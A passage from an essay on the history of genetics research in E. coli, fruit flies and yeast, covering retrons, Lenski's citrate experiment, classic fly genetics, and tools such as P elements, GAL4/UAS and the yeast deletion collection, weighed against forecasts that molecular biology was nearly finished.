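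In 2020, Adi Millman, Rotem Sorek and their colleagues found an answer by looking at the genes next to retrons. Bacteria tend to keep their genes for fighting phages close together, so an unexplained gene that appears beside known defence genes in many different genomes may be a defence gene as well. Retrons fitted this pattern. The group moved several into a laboratory strain of *E. coli* that lacked them, infected the cells with phages and found that some of the retrons gave protection.

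They then studied one retron in detail. *E. coli* has a group of proteins that destroys phage DNA, but many phages disable it. When one does, the retron triggers the death of the infected cell before the phage can multiply, which protects neighbouring bacteria.

Comparing bacteria again made the discovery possible, this time across thousands of genomes made available by cheap sequencing. The discovery settled an old puzzle and added a reverse transcriptase that guards bacteria against viruses to a quickly growing list of defences. It seems less fundamental than CRISPR, but more than a routine detail.

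### Citrate in Lenski's flasks

In February 1988 Richard Lenski started twelve populations from nearly identical *E. coli* cells to see how repeatable evolution is. Every day his laboratory moves 1 per cent of each population to a fresh flask. These cells multiply a hundredfold, which takes about 6.6 generations because each generation doubles the population. Every 500 generations the laboratory freezes a sample that it can later revive.

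The flasks contain a little glucose and a lot of citrate. *E. coli* normally can't feed on citrate when oxygen is present, and microbiologists use this inability to help identify the species. Lenski expected the bacteria to get better at using glucose, and they did. But after about 31,500 generations, or roughly fifteen years, bacteria in one of the twelve populations began to eat the citrate.

Zachary Blount, who later wrote *The unexhausted potential of E. coli*, worked with Lenski to find out why the bacteria had taken so long to evolve the ability to use citrate. It might have needed a single very rare mutation that could have happened at any time, or earlier mutations might have first made it more likely. To test this, they revived frozen bacteria from different generations and let them evolve again in many separate populations. If only a single rare mutation mattered, bacteria from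 early and late samples should have had the same chance of evolving the ability.

They reported in 2008 that citrate use had evolved again 17 times, always in bacteria from generation 20,000 or later, so something in the population's history had made it more likely. In 2012 they showed that the decisive mutation had duplicated a piece of DNA. The new copy put a gene for taking up citrate beside a promoter that is active when oxygen is present. A promoter is the place where a cell starts to copy a gene into RNA.

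In 2016 Dustin Van Hofwegen, Carolyn Hovde and Scott Minnich obtained citrate-eating *E. coli* within 12 to 100 generations by selecting for the ability directly. They argued that the ability took so long to appear in Lenski's experiment because of its conditions, in which the bacteria received new glucose every day. This is a good reason not to call citrate use an almost impossible innovation. But their argument doesn't explain why early and late bacteria did not do equally well under the same conditions in the replay experiments.

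The project mainly required flasks, a freezer and patience, although sequencing was needed to find the mutation. It depended mostly on a new question about *E. coli*, which was how much chance and earlier events shape evolution. This is a general question, but it was not among those that Brenner and Stent thought were nearly settled.

### Two recent searches

Jacob and Monod's own question, how cells adjust their genes to their surroundings, was still producing work in 2025. Röschinger, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *The Environment-Dependent Regulatory Landscape of the E. coli Genome*, note that for roughly 60 per cent of *E. coli* genes, databases contain no description of how the cell regulates them. The group studied 104 genes under 39 growth conditions, including different sugars, antibiotics, high salt and lack of oxygen. Some belonged to the y-ome, the set of *E. coli* genes that lack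 experimental evidence of function. The method works as follows:

1. The researchers ordered about 179,000 mutated versions of the promoters of these genes. They gave the versions short DNA "barcodes" and inserted them into *E. coli* genomes.
2. They grew the cells in each condition and counted the barcodes in both DNA and RNA. A barcode that is common in RNA relative to DNA belongs to a promoter that the cell is using heavily.
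3. For each letter of a promoter they calculated the mutual information, I = Σ p(m, x) log₂[p(m, x) / p(m)p(x)], where m is whether the letter is mutated and x is the level of expression. The result is zero if the mutation makes no difference. A cluster of high values suggests a place where a regulatory protein binds.
4. To identify the protein, they used the DNA of that site as bait in an extract of broken cells and analysed what stuck to it. They also compared the site with known ones in databases.

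They included 16 well-studied genes as a check. Binding sites that control use of the sugar arabinose appeared only when cells were growing on it, as earlier work predicted. The method missed the sites that repress the same genes when arabinose is absent, mainly because the most important one is too far from the gene to be in the stretch of DNA they had mutated.

Among the less familiar genes, the group found that the cell switches on two neighbouring y-ome genes, *ybiY* and *ybiW*, when it grows without oxygen, which nobody had reported before. Another gene, *yjbJ*, showed binding sites in only 8 of the 39 conditions, so a biologist who tried just a few conditions could easily have missed them. The group was also surprised by how often a single mutation created a new site where the cell starts copying DNA into RNA. But they often failed to identify the protein that binds to a site, and some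 findings appeared in only one of two repeats of the experiment.

Cheap DNA synthesis and sequencing made this study possible. It mostly adds detail to Jacob and Monod's model, which is more than sixty years old. But the amount of detail still missing is striking, given that they worked out the model in E. coli.

A search published in January 2026 needed less new technology. *Genome-wide screening of antibiotic survival genes in Escherichia coli MG1655* (Li, Gan and Fan, 2026) used an existing library of about 4,200 strains, each of which makes extra product from one *E. coli* gene. Earlier studies had mostly mixed thousands of these strains together, so they could miss a gene if its strain was rare in the mixture. Li, Gan and Fan tested each strain separately against 12 antibiotics, about 50,000 combinations in all, at three times the lowest dose that stops ordinary cells from growing. They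 then checked the genes that had helped cells survive in the standard strain MG1655.

The 172 candidates included several known resistance genes, as expected, but most were unfamiliar. Of the 20 genes that helped cells survive ampicillin, only one was a known ampicillin resistance gene. Two uncharacterized genes, *ycgY* and *ymjA*, let cells tolerate more than twelve times as much nalidixic acid.

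These genes are only candidates, because cells don't normally make so much of one product. The method also misses genes that work only together, such as those for the three parts of a well-known antibiotic pump, none of which protected against ampicillin on its own. The study examined an old question more thoroughly and added detail that may prove useful in medicine. It also shows how much routine labour a new list of leads can require in a species this well studied.

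### How well the forecasts held up

Brenner reviewed his forecast in a 1994 interview for Web of Stories. He still believed that by the early 1960s biologists had solved the problems of molecular biology in outline, and that he had been right, "if arrogant", to leave the rest to others. But he had come to think that routine work produces important problems that nobody can foresee.

His example was how cells copy DNA. He said biologists had thought this problem solved at least ten times, and each solution had raised another question. For instance, once they knew how the cell adds letters to a new strand, they found that it must also correct mistakes, and they had to look for the machinery that does so. He guaranteed that people would still be working on the problem in twenty years. They were still working on it in 2017, when James Graham, Kenneth Marians and Stephen Kowalczykowski watched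 individual *E. coli* copying machines at work. They found that the two new strands grow independently, with frequent pauses and changes of speed, whereas many biologists had assumed that the cell coordinates them closely.

Brenner's view resembles the model in which each finding makes others possible, except that he expected the new problems to become narrower. He suspected that DNA copying might eventually interest only a very small group of specialists. A field can then keep producing new questions indefinitely while fewer and fewer outsiders care about the answers.

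Much of the later record fits Stent's claim. The 2025 and 2026 searches filled in details, as did the discovery of most of the small proteins. None of the findings changed the basic account of the genetic code or of how cells copy and read genes.

CRISPR is the hardest case for Stent's forecast. It relies on the pairing of matching bases, which biologists had understood since 1953, but that doesn't make it a mere detail, because messenger RNA relies on the same pairing and the 1963 proposal used messenger RNA as the standard of a major discovery. A better defence of Stent is that every known cell uses messenger RNA, whereas fewer than half of bacterial species seem to have CRISPR. His forecast that nothing comparable lay ahead therefore looks wrong about how surprising and important later discoveries would be, but perhaps right about how universal they would be. The citrate experiment poses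 a different problem for Stent, because it used *E. coli* to study a general question that his history of the gene had left out.

These cases can't show whether discoveries became rarer, because this section includes only surprising ones. A rough comparison favours Stent's view. Between 1958 and 1966 biologists confirmed how DNA copies itself, discovered messenger RNA, proposed the operon model of gene control and finished deciphering the genetic code, all largely with *E. coli* and its phages. It is hard to name four later discoveries in *E. coli* that were as important, even though the period since then is about seven times as long.

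But the comparison is unfair to recent decades, because biologists can take a long time to recognize what they have found. They took about twenty years to explain the CRISPR repeats and about thirty to explain the retrons of *E. coli*. A list of great *E. coli* discoveries written in 1990 would have left out both, although the first reports were already in print.

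## The fruit fly: one species, a succession of research questions

When Benzer and Hogness gave up phages for the fruit fly in the 1960s, geneticists had already been breeding the fly in laboratories for about sixty years. The history of fly research divides into programmes, each with its own question. For each programme, we can ask whether biologists had answered the question by the time they dropped it or had only run out of ways to pursue it.

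### Morgan: are genes on chromosomes?

Thomas Hunt Morgan began studying heredity because he saw it as the key to development, the process that turns an egg into an animal, according to The Scientist's *Lords of the Fly, circa 1910*. His work on flies led him to a different problem, whether the "factors" that biologists now call genes were physical objects. In 1909 nobody had shown that they were, and Morgan was still complaining that his colleagues explained every awkward result by inventing another invisible factor.

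Then a male with white eyes instead of red appeared in a stock that had been running for nearly a year. Morgan (1910), in *Sex Limited Inheritance in Drosophila*, described three crosses:

1. He mated the male with its red-eyed sisters and got 1,237 red-eyed offspring. Three white-eyed males also appeared, which he put down to further mutation and ignored.
2. He bred the red-eyed offspring with each other. They produced 2,459 red-eyed females, 1,011 red-eyed males and 782 white-eyed males, but no white-eyed females.
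3. He mated the original male with some of its daughters and got 129 red-eyed females, 132 red-eyed males, 88 white-eyed females and 86 white-eyed males. Females could therefore have white eyes too.

A female fly has two X chromosomes, while a male has only one, from his mother. If the eye-colour gene is on the X, a son who inherits the white version will have white eyes, because he has no second copy to mask it. A daughter will have them only if she inherits the white version from both parents. Morgan wrote that the gene and the chromosome "have never existed apart", though he didn't say outright that the gene was part of the chromosome. White-eyed flies made up only 18 per cent of the second cross, not the expected quarter, probably because fewer of them survived.

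Calvin Bridges used exceptional flies to answer the objection that a gene might behave like a chromosome without being on one. When he crossed white-eyed females with red-eyed males, nearly all the daughters had red eyes, as expected, but a few had white. The Scientist's *Picturing Inheritance, 1916* puts such exceptions at about 1 in 1,600 females. Bridges reasoned that the mother's two X chromosomes had failed to separate, so that one egg received both. Microscopy showed that the exceptional daughters did have two X chromosomes and a Y, which linked their unusual inheritance to their unusual chromosomes.

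Meanwhile Alfred Sturtevant, still an undergraduate, had taken Morgan's breeding data home and spent most of a night making the first genetic map. Sturtevant (1913), in *The linear arrangement of six sex-linked factors in drosophila*, treated each per cent of offspring in which two genes had separated as one unit of distance between them. His counts for three genes on the X chromosome show how this gives their order:

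| Pair of genes | Flies counted | Flies in which the pair had separated | Distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| white eyes and vermilion eyes | 1,584 | 471 | 29.7 |
| vermilion eyes and miniature wings | 573 | 17 | 3.0 |
| white eyes and miniature wings | 6,116 | 2,062 | 33.7 |

White and miniature are farthest apart, so vermilion must lie between them. The two shorter distances add up to 32.7, close to the 33.7 Sturtevant measured directly. Over long distances, the sums no longer matched the direct measurements. The short steps between the genes at the two ends of his map added up to 57.6 units, but those genes separated in only about 37.5 per cent of flies. Sturtevant realized that if the chromosomes swap segments twice between two genes, the genes end up together again and the fly looks as if no swap had happened.

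By 1915 the group could sort the fly's mutant genes into four sets that tended to be inherited together, and the fly has four pairs of chromosomes. *Localization of the hereditary material in the germ cells* (1915) compared the two. Mapping continued, with no shortage of mutants, but the main question, whether chromosomes carry the genes, had been answered.

The slowdown is visible in one offshoot, the study of interference. Sturtevant noticed this effect, in which a swap at one point seemed to make another swap nearby less likely. In one of his crosses, according to *Genetic Interference*, the yellow and white genes separated in 1 of 69 eggs when there was no swap nearby, and in 1 of 441 when there was. The difference could easily have been due to chance (P was about 0.25), but later work confirmed the effect. Flies supplied most of the evidence on interference for the next forty years,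 but in that time researchers mainly repeated Sturtevant's finding and argued over how to measure it.

Even so, biologists had moved on from this question without settling it. *Meiotic Crossover Patterning*, a recent review, still treats interference as an open research topic. *Non-uniform chromosomal SNP density biases sites of meiotic crossovers in Drosophila melanogaster* went back to some of the earliest X-chromosome data and found an almost perfectly linear relationship (r² above 0.99) between each gene's place on the old map and its position in the DNA sequence. Later maps were less regular. The researchers suspect that DNA differences between the strains used in those later crosses distorted the results, and that the early geneticists avoided the problem because they all used the same stock.

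### Muller: what makes a gene change?

*The Fruit Fly Group Contributes Key Discoveries to Genetics* explains that mutants were valuable but arose too rarely for anyone to study mutation itself. Hermann Muller, who had left Morgan's group in 1915, wanted to know what a gene is and what makes it change. He needed a way to count mutations without relying on a sharp-eyed observer.

His solution was an X chromosome called ClB. The C stands for an inversion, a stretch of chromosome turned back to front, which keeps ClB from swapping segments with its partner. The l is a mutation that kills any male who inherits it, and the B gives females narrow "Bar" eyes. The test worked like this:

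1. Muller exposed males to X-rays and mated them with females that carried ClB.
2. He picked out the Bar-eyed daughters. Each had ClB from her mother and an irradiated X from her father.
3. He mated each of these daughters separately. Her sons with ClB died, so any surviving sons had the irradiated X. If the X-rays had caused a new lethal mutation on it, those sons died as well, and the bottle contained no males at all.

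In 1927 Muller reported that his heaviest X-ray doses had raised the mutation rate about 150-fold. Almost everything in the experiment came from Morgan's laboratory, including the habit of thinking in single genes. *Technology in scientific practice*, a history of this work, argues that Morgan's group treated each mutant fly as representing one changed gene, and that Muller therefore looked only for such changes. Lewis Stadler, who irradiated maize, came to suspect that many X-ray "mutations" were missing or rearranged pieces of chromosome.

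X-rays gave geneticists as many mutants as they could use, but the fly crosses that detected mutations didn't show what a gene is made of. Muller had suggested in 1921 that phages might be something like free genes, which chemists could study directly. In 1935 Max Delbrück, then a young physicist in Berlin, co-wrote a paper that used X-ray data from flies to argue that a gene is a molecule. Two years later he came to Morgan's department at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), planning to work on flies. He found the fly papers forbidding, recalling genotypes about a mile long, and took up phages instead.

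Delbrück's difficulty counts against Weber's view that accumulated tools keep biologists with an old organism. Twenty-five years of mutants and maps helped people trained to use them but hindered a newcomer. Muller and his colleagues ran out of ways to pursue his question about the gene in flies while it was still largely unanswered, and other researchers answered it with bacteria and phages.

### Dobzhansky: how much do wild populations vary?

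Theodosius Dobzhansky came from the Soviet Union in 1927 to work with Morgan. He wanted to know how much genetic variation wild populations contain and whether natural selection acts on it. Laboratory *D. melanogaster*, bred for uniformity, was poorly suited to these questions. Dobzhansky did his best-known work on a North American relative, *Drosophila pseudoobscura*, which Sturtevant was also studying.

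The giant chromosomes in the salivary glands of fly larvae have visible bands, so geneticists can see under a microscope where a stretch has been inverted. Dobzhansky found that wild *D. pseudoobscura* carried several versions of one chromosome, and that their proportions changed with the seasons on a Californian mountain. To test whether selection was responsible, he and Sewall Wright put mixed populations into cages. In warm cages, a version called Standard rose from about 10 per cent to about 70 per cent and then levelled off. Chance would not have pushed separate cages in the same direction. The levelling off suggested that flies with one copy of each version did best, which keeps both versions in the population.

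The programme slowed because inversions and lethal mutations are only a small part of what can vary. In 1966 Richard Lewontin, a former student of Dobzhansky's, and John Hubby got round this by comparing proteins. About a third of the 18 genes they examined in *D. pseudoobscura* varied. This settled the argument over whether variation was common and started a longer one over whether selection or chance maintains it. *Meiotic Transmission of Drosophila pseudoobscura Chromosomal Arrangements* later returned to the old crosses, comparing results that Dobzhansky and Carl Epling had published with the ratios expected without selection.

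In this work, Dobzhansky applied the methods and ideas developed with *D. melanogaster* to a different species. The work is often credited to "the fruit fly", but it is weak evidence that *D. melanogaster* itself remained useful.

### The middle of the century

Most accounts agree that the fly lost standing after about 1940, but they differ on how much. Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard (2022) write in *Developmental genetics with model organisms* that once biologists knew that genes are made of DNA, much research turned to *E. coli* and its phages, which were simple enough to show how genes work in molecular detail. According to yourgenome's *Fruit flies in the laboratory*, fly research stayed productive from the 1940s to the early 1970s and techniques improved, but for a long time nobody could tell whether it would lead to anything really significant.

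George Beadle's work on flies raised the question of what genes do chemically, but he switched to a bread mould that was much better suited to answering it. In the 1930s he and Boris Ephrussi transplanted eye-forming tissue from one fly larva into another. Tissue from a *vermilion* mutant developed normal colour inside a *cinnabar* larva, but *cinnabar* tissue stayed *cinnabar* inside a *vermilion* larva. This meant the two genes control successive steps in making a pigment, with *vermilion* acting first. Beadle then spent years trying to identify the chemicals involved. In 1941 he and Edward Tatum reversed the procedure. They took the mould, *Neurospora*, whose chemical needs they already knew, and looked for mutants that could no longer make a particular nutrient.

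The 49-year gap between Nobel Prizes for fly research exaggerates the decline. *The secret lives of Drosophila flies* lists prizes in 1933 (Morgan), 1946 (Muller), 1995 and 2011, but the 1995 prize rewarded work that had started in the 1940s. None of these accounts includes a count of laboratories or findings, so although they are good evidence that the fly lost its central place in research on the gene, they are weak evidence that a year's work on flies yielded less than before.

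Researchers could return to the fly after the lull only if its mutant strains had also survived. Flies can't be stored in a freezer as bacteria and roundworms can. Why Evolution Is True's *Fruit fly central* (2020), by a geneticist who kept hundreds of strains, describes moving each one to fresh food every couple of weeks. The stock centre at Bloomington, Indiana, now does this for about 77,000 strains. Kohler's *Lords of the Fly* describes how Morgan's group had built a network for exchanging stocks. Fly laboratories went on feeding their mutants while other areas of genetics were more fashionable.

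### Lewis: extra wings and the order of the body

Edward Lewis, a student of Sturtevant's, was among those who kept working on fruit flies. From 1946 he studied homeotic mutants, flies in which one part of the body develops as another. Bridges had found the first *bithorax* mutant in 1915. A normal fly has one pair of wings and, behind them, a pair of small balancing organs called halteres. In *bithorax* mutants, the halteres partly develop into wings.

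Lewis began with a question about the origin of new genes, not about development. He wanted to know whether they arise when an old gene is duplicated and one copy takes on a new job. The *bithorax* region looked like an example because it contained several mutations that were very close together and had similar effects. To separate them, he had to push Sturtevant's method to its limit, breeding huge numbers of flies to find the few in which a swap had occurred between the mutations.

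Edward Lewis produced a fly with four full-sized wings by combining mutations in a chromosome region called the bithorax complex. In 1978 he reported that in embryos lacking the whole region, every segment from the back of the thorax almost to the tail developed like the segment that normally carries the wings. The region therefore normally makes these segments different from one another. He also found that the parts of the region lie along the chromosome in the same order as the body segments they affect.

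After more than thirty years of crosses, Lewis still did not know what any of these genes made. He thought there were many of them, perhaps one for each segment. His crosses had mapped the region correctly, but in the 1980s molecular work and further genetics showed that it has only three protein-coding genes, and that many of his "genes" were switches that control them. Hogness, who spent part of 1968 in Lewis's laboratory, recalls in the account published by Kingsley and Talbot that he chose the fly partly because its giant chromosomes already provided the best physical map of genes in any higher organism. His group isolated DNA from one of Lewis's genes in 1979, and biologists later recognized relatives of these genes in other animals.

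### Benzer: can a single gene change behaviour?

Seymour Benzer had mapped the inside of a phage gene in great detail, and in the 1960s he began to study behaviour with the same approach, using large numbers of organisms. For his first screen, published in 1967, he put flies in a tube with a light at the far end. He moved the ones that ran towards the light into a second tube, tested both groups again, and repeated this until the flies were sorted by how often they had responded.

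In 1971 his student Ronald Konopka used a similar approach to look for the body's clock. Adult flies normally emerge from their pupal cases around dawn, and they keep a daily rhythm even in constant darkness. Konopka treated males with a chemical that causes mutations and mated them with females whose two X chromosomes were joined. Sons of such females get their X from their father, so Konopka could breed a line of males with the same treated X. He then looked for lines that emerged at the wrong times.

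Konopka found three mutants: one had no rhythm, and the other two had days of about 19 and 28 hours. All three mutations were in the same gene, which he and Benzer named *period*. It lies very close to *white*, the gene that Morgan had studied in 1910. The joined X chromosomes also came from Morgan's laboratory, where Lilian Morgan had discovered them in the early 1920s.

Some behaviour geneticists distrusted the use of single-gene mutants to study behaviour. Jerry Hirsch, who had bred flies over many generations to climb up or down, thought that behaviour normally depends on many genes with small effects. Breaking one gene can ruin a behaviour without showing how it normally works, just as cutting a fuel line stops a car. This objection is fair for many behavioural mutants, but it is less convincing for *period*, because a sick fly might lose its rhythm but would be unlikely to keep accurate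 time on a 19-hour day.

Other behavioural mutants followed. In Google Arts & Culture's *How the Humble Fruit Fly Changed Science*, Obaid Siddiqi, who later worked on fly neurogenetics in India, recalls a lecture by David Suzuki, who kept a tube of mutants in his coat pocket. When Suzuki took out the tube and let go of it, the flies fell to the bottom, paralysed. Siddiqi thought the mutation might be blocking their nerves, and the gene turned out to encode part of the channel that nerve cells use to fire.

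As with Lewis's work, progress on *period* then had to wait. Researchers could use crosses to locate the gene and show that it mattered, but they could not determine what it did until two groups isolated its DNA in 1984. Three of the researchers involved shared a Nobel Prize in 2017. Many questions about behaviour remain open, and researchers can now study them with a connectome, a map of the fly's neurons and their connections.

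### The Heidelberg screen: which genes lay out the body?

Fly geneticists had mostly studied adults, because the eggs are opaque and the adults have many visible features. Embryologists suspected that substances in different parts of the egg determine what cells become, but according to Irion and Nüsslein-Volhard, early screens for those substances failed. In Heidelberg in the late 1970s, Christiane Nüsslein-Volhard and Eric Wieschaus decided to look at the skin of the larva. Rows of tiny hooks mark each segment, so a missing or reversed part of the body is easy to see.

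Their screen had to find mutations that kill the embryo, which nobody can keep by breeding from the victims:

1. They gave males a chemical that causes mutations, mated them, and started a separate family from each of many offspring, so that each family carried one treated chromosome.
2. They paired that chromosome with a balancer, which has several inversions and a visible marker. The balancer prevented swaps and showed which flies carried the treated chromosome.
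3. They bred the carriers in each family with each other. On average a quarter of the embryos received two copies of the treated chromosome, and if it had a lethal mutation these embryos died.
4. They made the dead embryos transparent and examined the pattern of hooks under a microscope.

Balancers use the same trick as Muller's ClB. According to *A perspective on Drosophila genetics and its insight into human neurodegenerative disease*, balancers made it practical, from the early 1970s, to screen whole chromosomes for this kind of defect. Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus screened the main chromosomes one at a time and used further genetic tricks to kill unwanted flies, so they did not have to sort each generation by hand.

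Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus's first report, in 1980, described 15 genes that affect the number or direction of the segments. Some mutants lacked several neighbouring segments, some lacked parts of every second one, and in others part of each segment was replaced by a mirror image of the rest. The screens produced about 600 mutants in 120 genes. Hans Gloor had already described one of the 15 genes, *Krüppel*, in 1950, but without the others to compare it with, nobody could see that it belonged to a larger group of genes affecting the segments.

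The totals also show, more directly than is possible in most research programmes, how close the screens came to finding every gene they could detect. They found five mutants per gene on average. If every gene were equally easy to hit, the chance of missing a given gene would be e⁻⁵, or about 0.7 per cent, and the screens would have missed about one gene. Real genes differ in how easily they mutate, so the true number missed must be higher. Still, most new mutations were in genes that the screens had already found.

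The question they had nearly answered was narrow: which of an embryo's own genes visibly change the larva's skin when broken? Researchers in Tübingen and Princeton then ran similar screens for genes that act in the mother while she makes the egg. They found about 30, which surprisingly fell into only four groups. One gene, *bicoid*, supplied what the embryologists had been looking for. The mother places its RNA at the front of the egg, and the protein spreads backwards and thins out, so its concentration in each region indicates the distance from the front. Geneticists were now studying how an embryo develops, the problem that had first drawn Morgan to heredity.

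In *The Reduction of Classical Experimental Embryology to Molecular Developmental Biology*, Weber argues that shared experimental practices connect the old embryology with the new genetics more closely than shared explanations do. The history of fly research supports this fairly well. The embryologists' question remained after their methods fell out of use, and researchers from a different tradition answered part of it with fly stocks that earlier geneticists had built for other purposes.

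Since then this programme may have slowed as well. *Boosting life sciences research in Brazil*, which argues for a local stock centre, found that the number of papers on fly development rose steeply from the early 1990s, then levelled off over roughly the last ten years it covered. Developmental biology as a whole followed much the same curve, so the levelling off may not be due to the fly. In *Taking Stock of the Drosophila Research Ecosystem*, Bilder and Irvine (2017) deny that the fly is a "legacy" organism and say that new techniques and ideas keep reviving research on it. They are fly researchers arguing for steady funding, but the history since 1910 partly supports them.

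### Could anyone have predicted the recovery?

The fruit fly shows that a species can become productive for research again after a lull of decades, so a lull is poor evidence that a species is used up. By the 1950s, the fly's main question in genetics was settled, and microbes were better suited to the next one. A geneticist who concluded from this that the fly was finished would have been wrong.

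Around 1940, an observer comparing recent results from the fruit fly and the flour moth *Ephestia* would have had no good reason to expect more from the fly. Alfred Kühn's group was using the moth to study the chemistry of eye colour, the same problem that Beadle was struggling with in flies, and was doing at least as well. Yet the moth never had a second period of prominence, as the fly did.

The fly had more mutants, better maps and more people who knew how to use them, which helped its recovery. But the recovery also required developmental biologists interested in what a fly could offer, phage researchers looking for a new organism, and gene-isolation methods developed through work on bacteria. We can't tell from a single history how often these conditions occur together. Nor can we tell whether each laboratory found more after 1980 than before, since the number of people working on flies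 was also growing.

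## What happened when a new tool arrived

In an account published by Kingsley and Talbot, David Hogness dated the "explosion" in the molecular genetics of development to 1980 for two reasons. His group had just invented methods for isolating almost any fly gene with a known mutant, and Nüsslein-Volhard and Wieschaus had just reported a large set of mutants worth investigating. He credits both, but many histories of biology give most of the credit to the methods. In the fixed-pool model, a new tool should produce a jump in discoveries and then a decline. Biologists know when each tool arrived, so they can look for this pattern.

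### P elements: putting genes into flies

In 1980 fly researchers could take a gene out of the animal but had no reliable way to put one in. The solution came from an old problem in fly breeding. When geneticists mated wild males with females from laboratory stocks, the offspring were often sterile and carried many new mutations. At a meeting that year, William Engels attributed this to a family of mobile pieces of DNA called P elements. Gerald Rubin, who had trained with Hogness, recalls in an interview, *Building genetic tools in Drosophila research* (2016), that he and two colleagues planned a test of this idea in the lunch queue after the talk. They found P elements inside *white* genes that had mutated in such crosses.

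A complete P element has about 3,000 base pairs. It contains the gene for an enzyme that cuts the element out of a chromosome and inserts it somewhere else. Rubin and Allan Spradling used this to carry other genes:

1. They placed a normal copy of *rosy*, an eye-colour gene, inside a P element.
2. They injected the DNA into very young *rosy* mutant embryos, together with a source of the enzyme, close to the cells that would later form eggs or sperm.
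3. In some of those cells the enzyme moved the element, and the gene inside it, into a chromosome.
4. They bred the surviving flies and looked for offspring with normal eye colour.

*Genetic transformation of Drosophila with transposable element vectors* (1982) reported that using a transposable element to insert DNA into fruit flies worked in 20 to 50 per cent of the injected embryos. The companion paper, *Transposition of cloned P elements into Drosophila germ line chromosomes* (1982), showed that the enzyme that moves the element left behind any injected DNA outside it, so researchers could control what they were adding.

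Geneticists could now test whether a particular piece of DNA was enough to repair a mutant. In 1984 two groups restored a daily rhythm to Konopka's arrhythmic mutant flies by inserting DNA from the *period* region.

Rubin says many laboratories very quickly produced a great deal of data, and he credits the combination of gene isolation with the mutants fly geneticists already had. He also claims this work first revealed most components of the signalling pathways in human cells. That probably overstates the fly's role, since research on worms and mammalian cells revealed many of them. Although he and Hogness both built tools, neither thinks a tool alone caused the burst of data.

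P elements also disable genes by landing in them, and because researchers know the element's sequence, they can find the damaged gene. *Gene Disruptions Using P Transposable Elements* (Spradling, Stern and colleagues, 1995) described a large programme to disrupt fly genes this way. According to *The Little Fly that Could*, a review of fly genomics, the project eventually obtained single insertions in over 30 per cent of fly genes. P elements favour some sites and avoid others, so their returns fell and the project turned to other mobile elements for the remaining genes.

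Mosquitoes offer a rough comparison. P elements have never worked outside fruit flies and their close relatives, according to *The hAT-family transposable element, hopper, from Bactrocera dorsalis is a functional vector*. Researchers first inserted genes into mosquitoes in 1998, using different elements, as *Gene Drive for Mosquito Control* recounts. That was sixteen years after they first did so in fruit flies. But mosquitoes are harder to rear and had fewer visible markers, so the tool can't explain all of the difference in what biologists learned from the two insects.

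### GAL4/UAS: choosing where a gene is active

After 1982, researchers could add a gene to a fly but had little control over which cells used it. They could attach the gene to a switch that responds to heat, but then cells all over the body turned it on. They could also attach it to the promoter of a known fly gene, but this limited them to promoters that somebody had already isolated. If the added gene was harmful, the flies died, so nobody could keep a stock.

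GAL4 is a yeast protein that switches on genes next to a particular DNA sequence, called UAS. In 1988 Mark Ptashne's laboratory showed that it also works in flies, plants and mammalian cells, according to *Stage-specific modulation of Drosophila gene expression with muscle GAL4 promoters*. In 1993 Andrea Brand and Norbert Perrimon turned this into a system with two sets of flies:

1. They used a P element to insert the GAL4 gene at random places in the genome. If it landed near DNA that activates genes in muscle, for example, the fly's muscle cells made GAL4.
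2. In a separate strain they inserted the gene they wanted to study, with UAS in front of it. Flies have no GAL4 of their own, so the gene stayed off.
3. They crossed the two strains. The offspring switched on the gene only in the cells that made GAL4.

Both parent strains stay healthy even if the combination kills their offspring. A laboratory that keeps 250 stocks, 200 of them GAL4 strains and 50 UAS strains, can also make 10,000 different crosses. Brand and Perrimon's first search produced 220 GAL4 strains.

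The most famous early result concerned *eyeless*, a mutation that fly geneticists had known since 1915. Flies with the mutation have small eyes or none, which shows that an eye needs the gene but not that the gene can start one. Halder, Callaerts and Gehring (1995), in *Induction of Ectopic Eyes by Targeted Expression of the eyeless Gene*, used GAL4 to switch the gene on in the larval tissues that become wings, legs and antennae. With the best GAL4 strain, all the flies that inherited both parts grew extra eye tissue. One eye on a wing had about 350 facets, while a normal eye has about 800. The mouse version of the gene also made flies grow extra eye tissue.

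Halder and colleagues called *eyeless* the master control gene for the eye. Later experiments weakened that description, because switching on some other genes in the same network can also start an eye, and *eyeless* can do it only in certain tissues. The tool also had limits, since only three of the roughly 20 GAL4 strains the group tried produced living adults. But the group answered a question about an eighty-year-old mutation within two years of getting the tool.

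Researchers have since used GAL4 to control newer tools. *Expression Pattern of the AB1-Gal4 Driver in Drosophila Third-Instar Larvae* lists several, including parts of the CRISPR editing system and RNA interference, which blocks a gene by destroying its messenger RNA. In 2007 a group in Vienna published a collection of UAS strains for RNA interference that covered 88 per cent of fly genes. Anyone with a suitable GAL4 strain could then test most of the fly's genes in a single tissue.

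### A strain for every gene in yeast and E. coli

Mutant screens in yeast kept hitting the same genes while missing others. In 1998 a consortium of laboratories began deleting every yeast gene in turn. Giaever and Nislow (2014), in *The Yeast Deletion Collection*, recount how the organizers got round an NIH limit of $500,000 a year by winning two grants, of $1.26 million and $1.05 million. That comes to about $390 per gene, not counting any work that the grants did not pay for. The method depends on the readiness of yeast cells to swap a stretch of their own DNA for a new piece with matching ends:

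1. The researchers made a piece of DNA containing a drug-resistance gene, with ends that matched the DNA on either side of the target gene. They also included short "barcodes" that were different for each target.
2. They put it into yeast cells and added the drug. The survivors had taken up the new DNA, and the researchers checked that it had replaced the right gene.
3. To test all the strains at once, they mixed them, grew the mixture under some stress, and measured how common each barcode was before and after. If a barcode became rarer, the missing gene had helped cells cope with that stress.

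The collection, completed in 2002, showed that yeast can't grow without about 19 per cent of its genes. In four of the conditions tested, fewer than 7 per cent of the genes that cells turned up were also necessary for the best growth. This contradicted the common assumption that the genes a cell turns up under stress are the ones it needs to survive that stress.

Many findings were new roles for genes that already had names. One early screen looked for genes that affect how cells respond to a toxin made by some yeast strains. It found 268. Biologists had previously linked only 15 of them to the toxin, although 226 had names from earlier work on something else. Geneticists would have missed most of them with a narrower screen or by guessing which genes to test.

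About 80 per cent of the deletions had no obvious effect in rich food. Hillenmeyer, Fung and colleagues (2008), in *The Chemical Genomic Portrait of Yeast*, therefore ran 1,144 tests with different chemicals and conditions, and found a measurable effect on growth for 97 per cent of genes. But a strain's slow growth in the presence of a drug is only a clue to what the missing gene does, and biologists still have to follow it up.

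By 2014 researchers had used the collection in more than 1,000 screens. Its easiest findings seem to have come early. In 2002 the first screen for genes involved in making and germinating spores doubled the number known to affect spore formation. A germination screen in 2011 added two genes to those already implicated. The two screens had slightly different targets, so the comparison is only suggestive.

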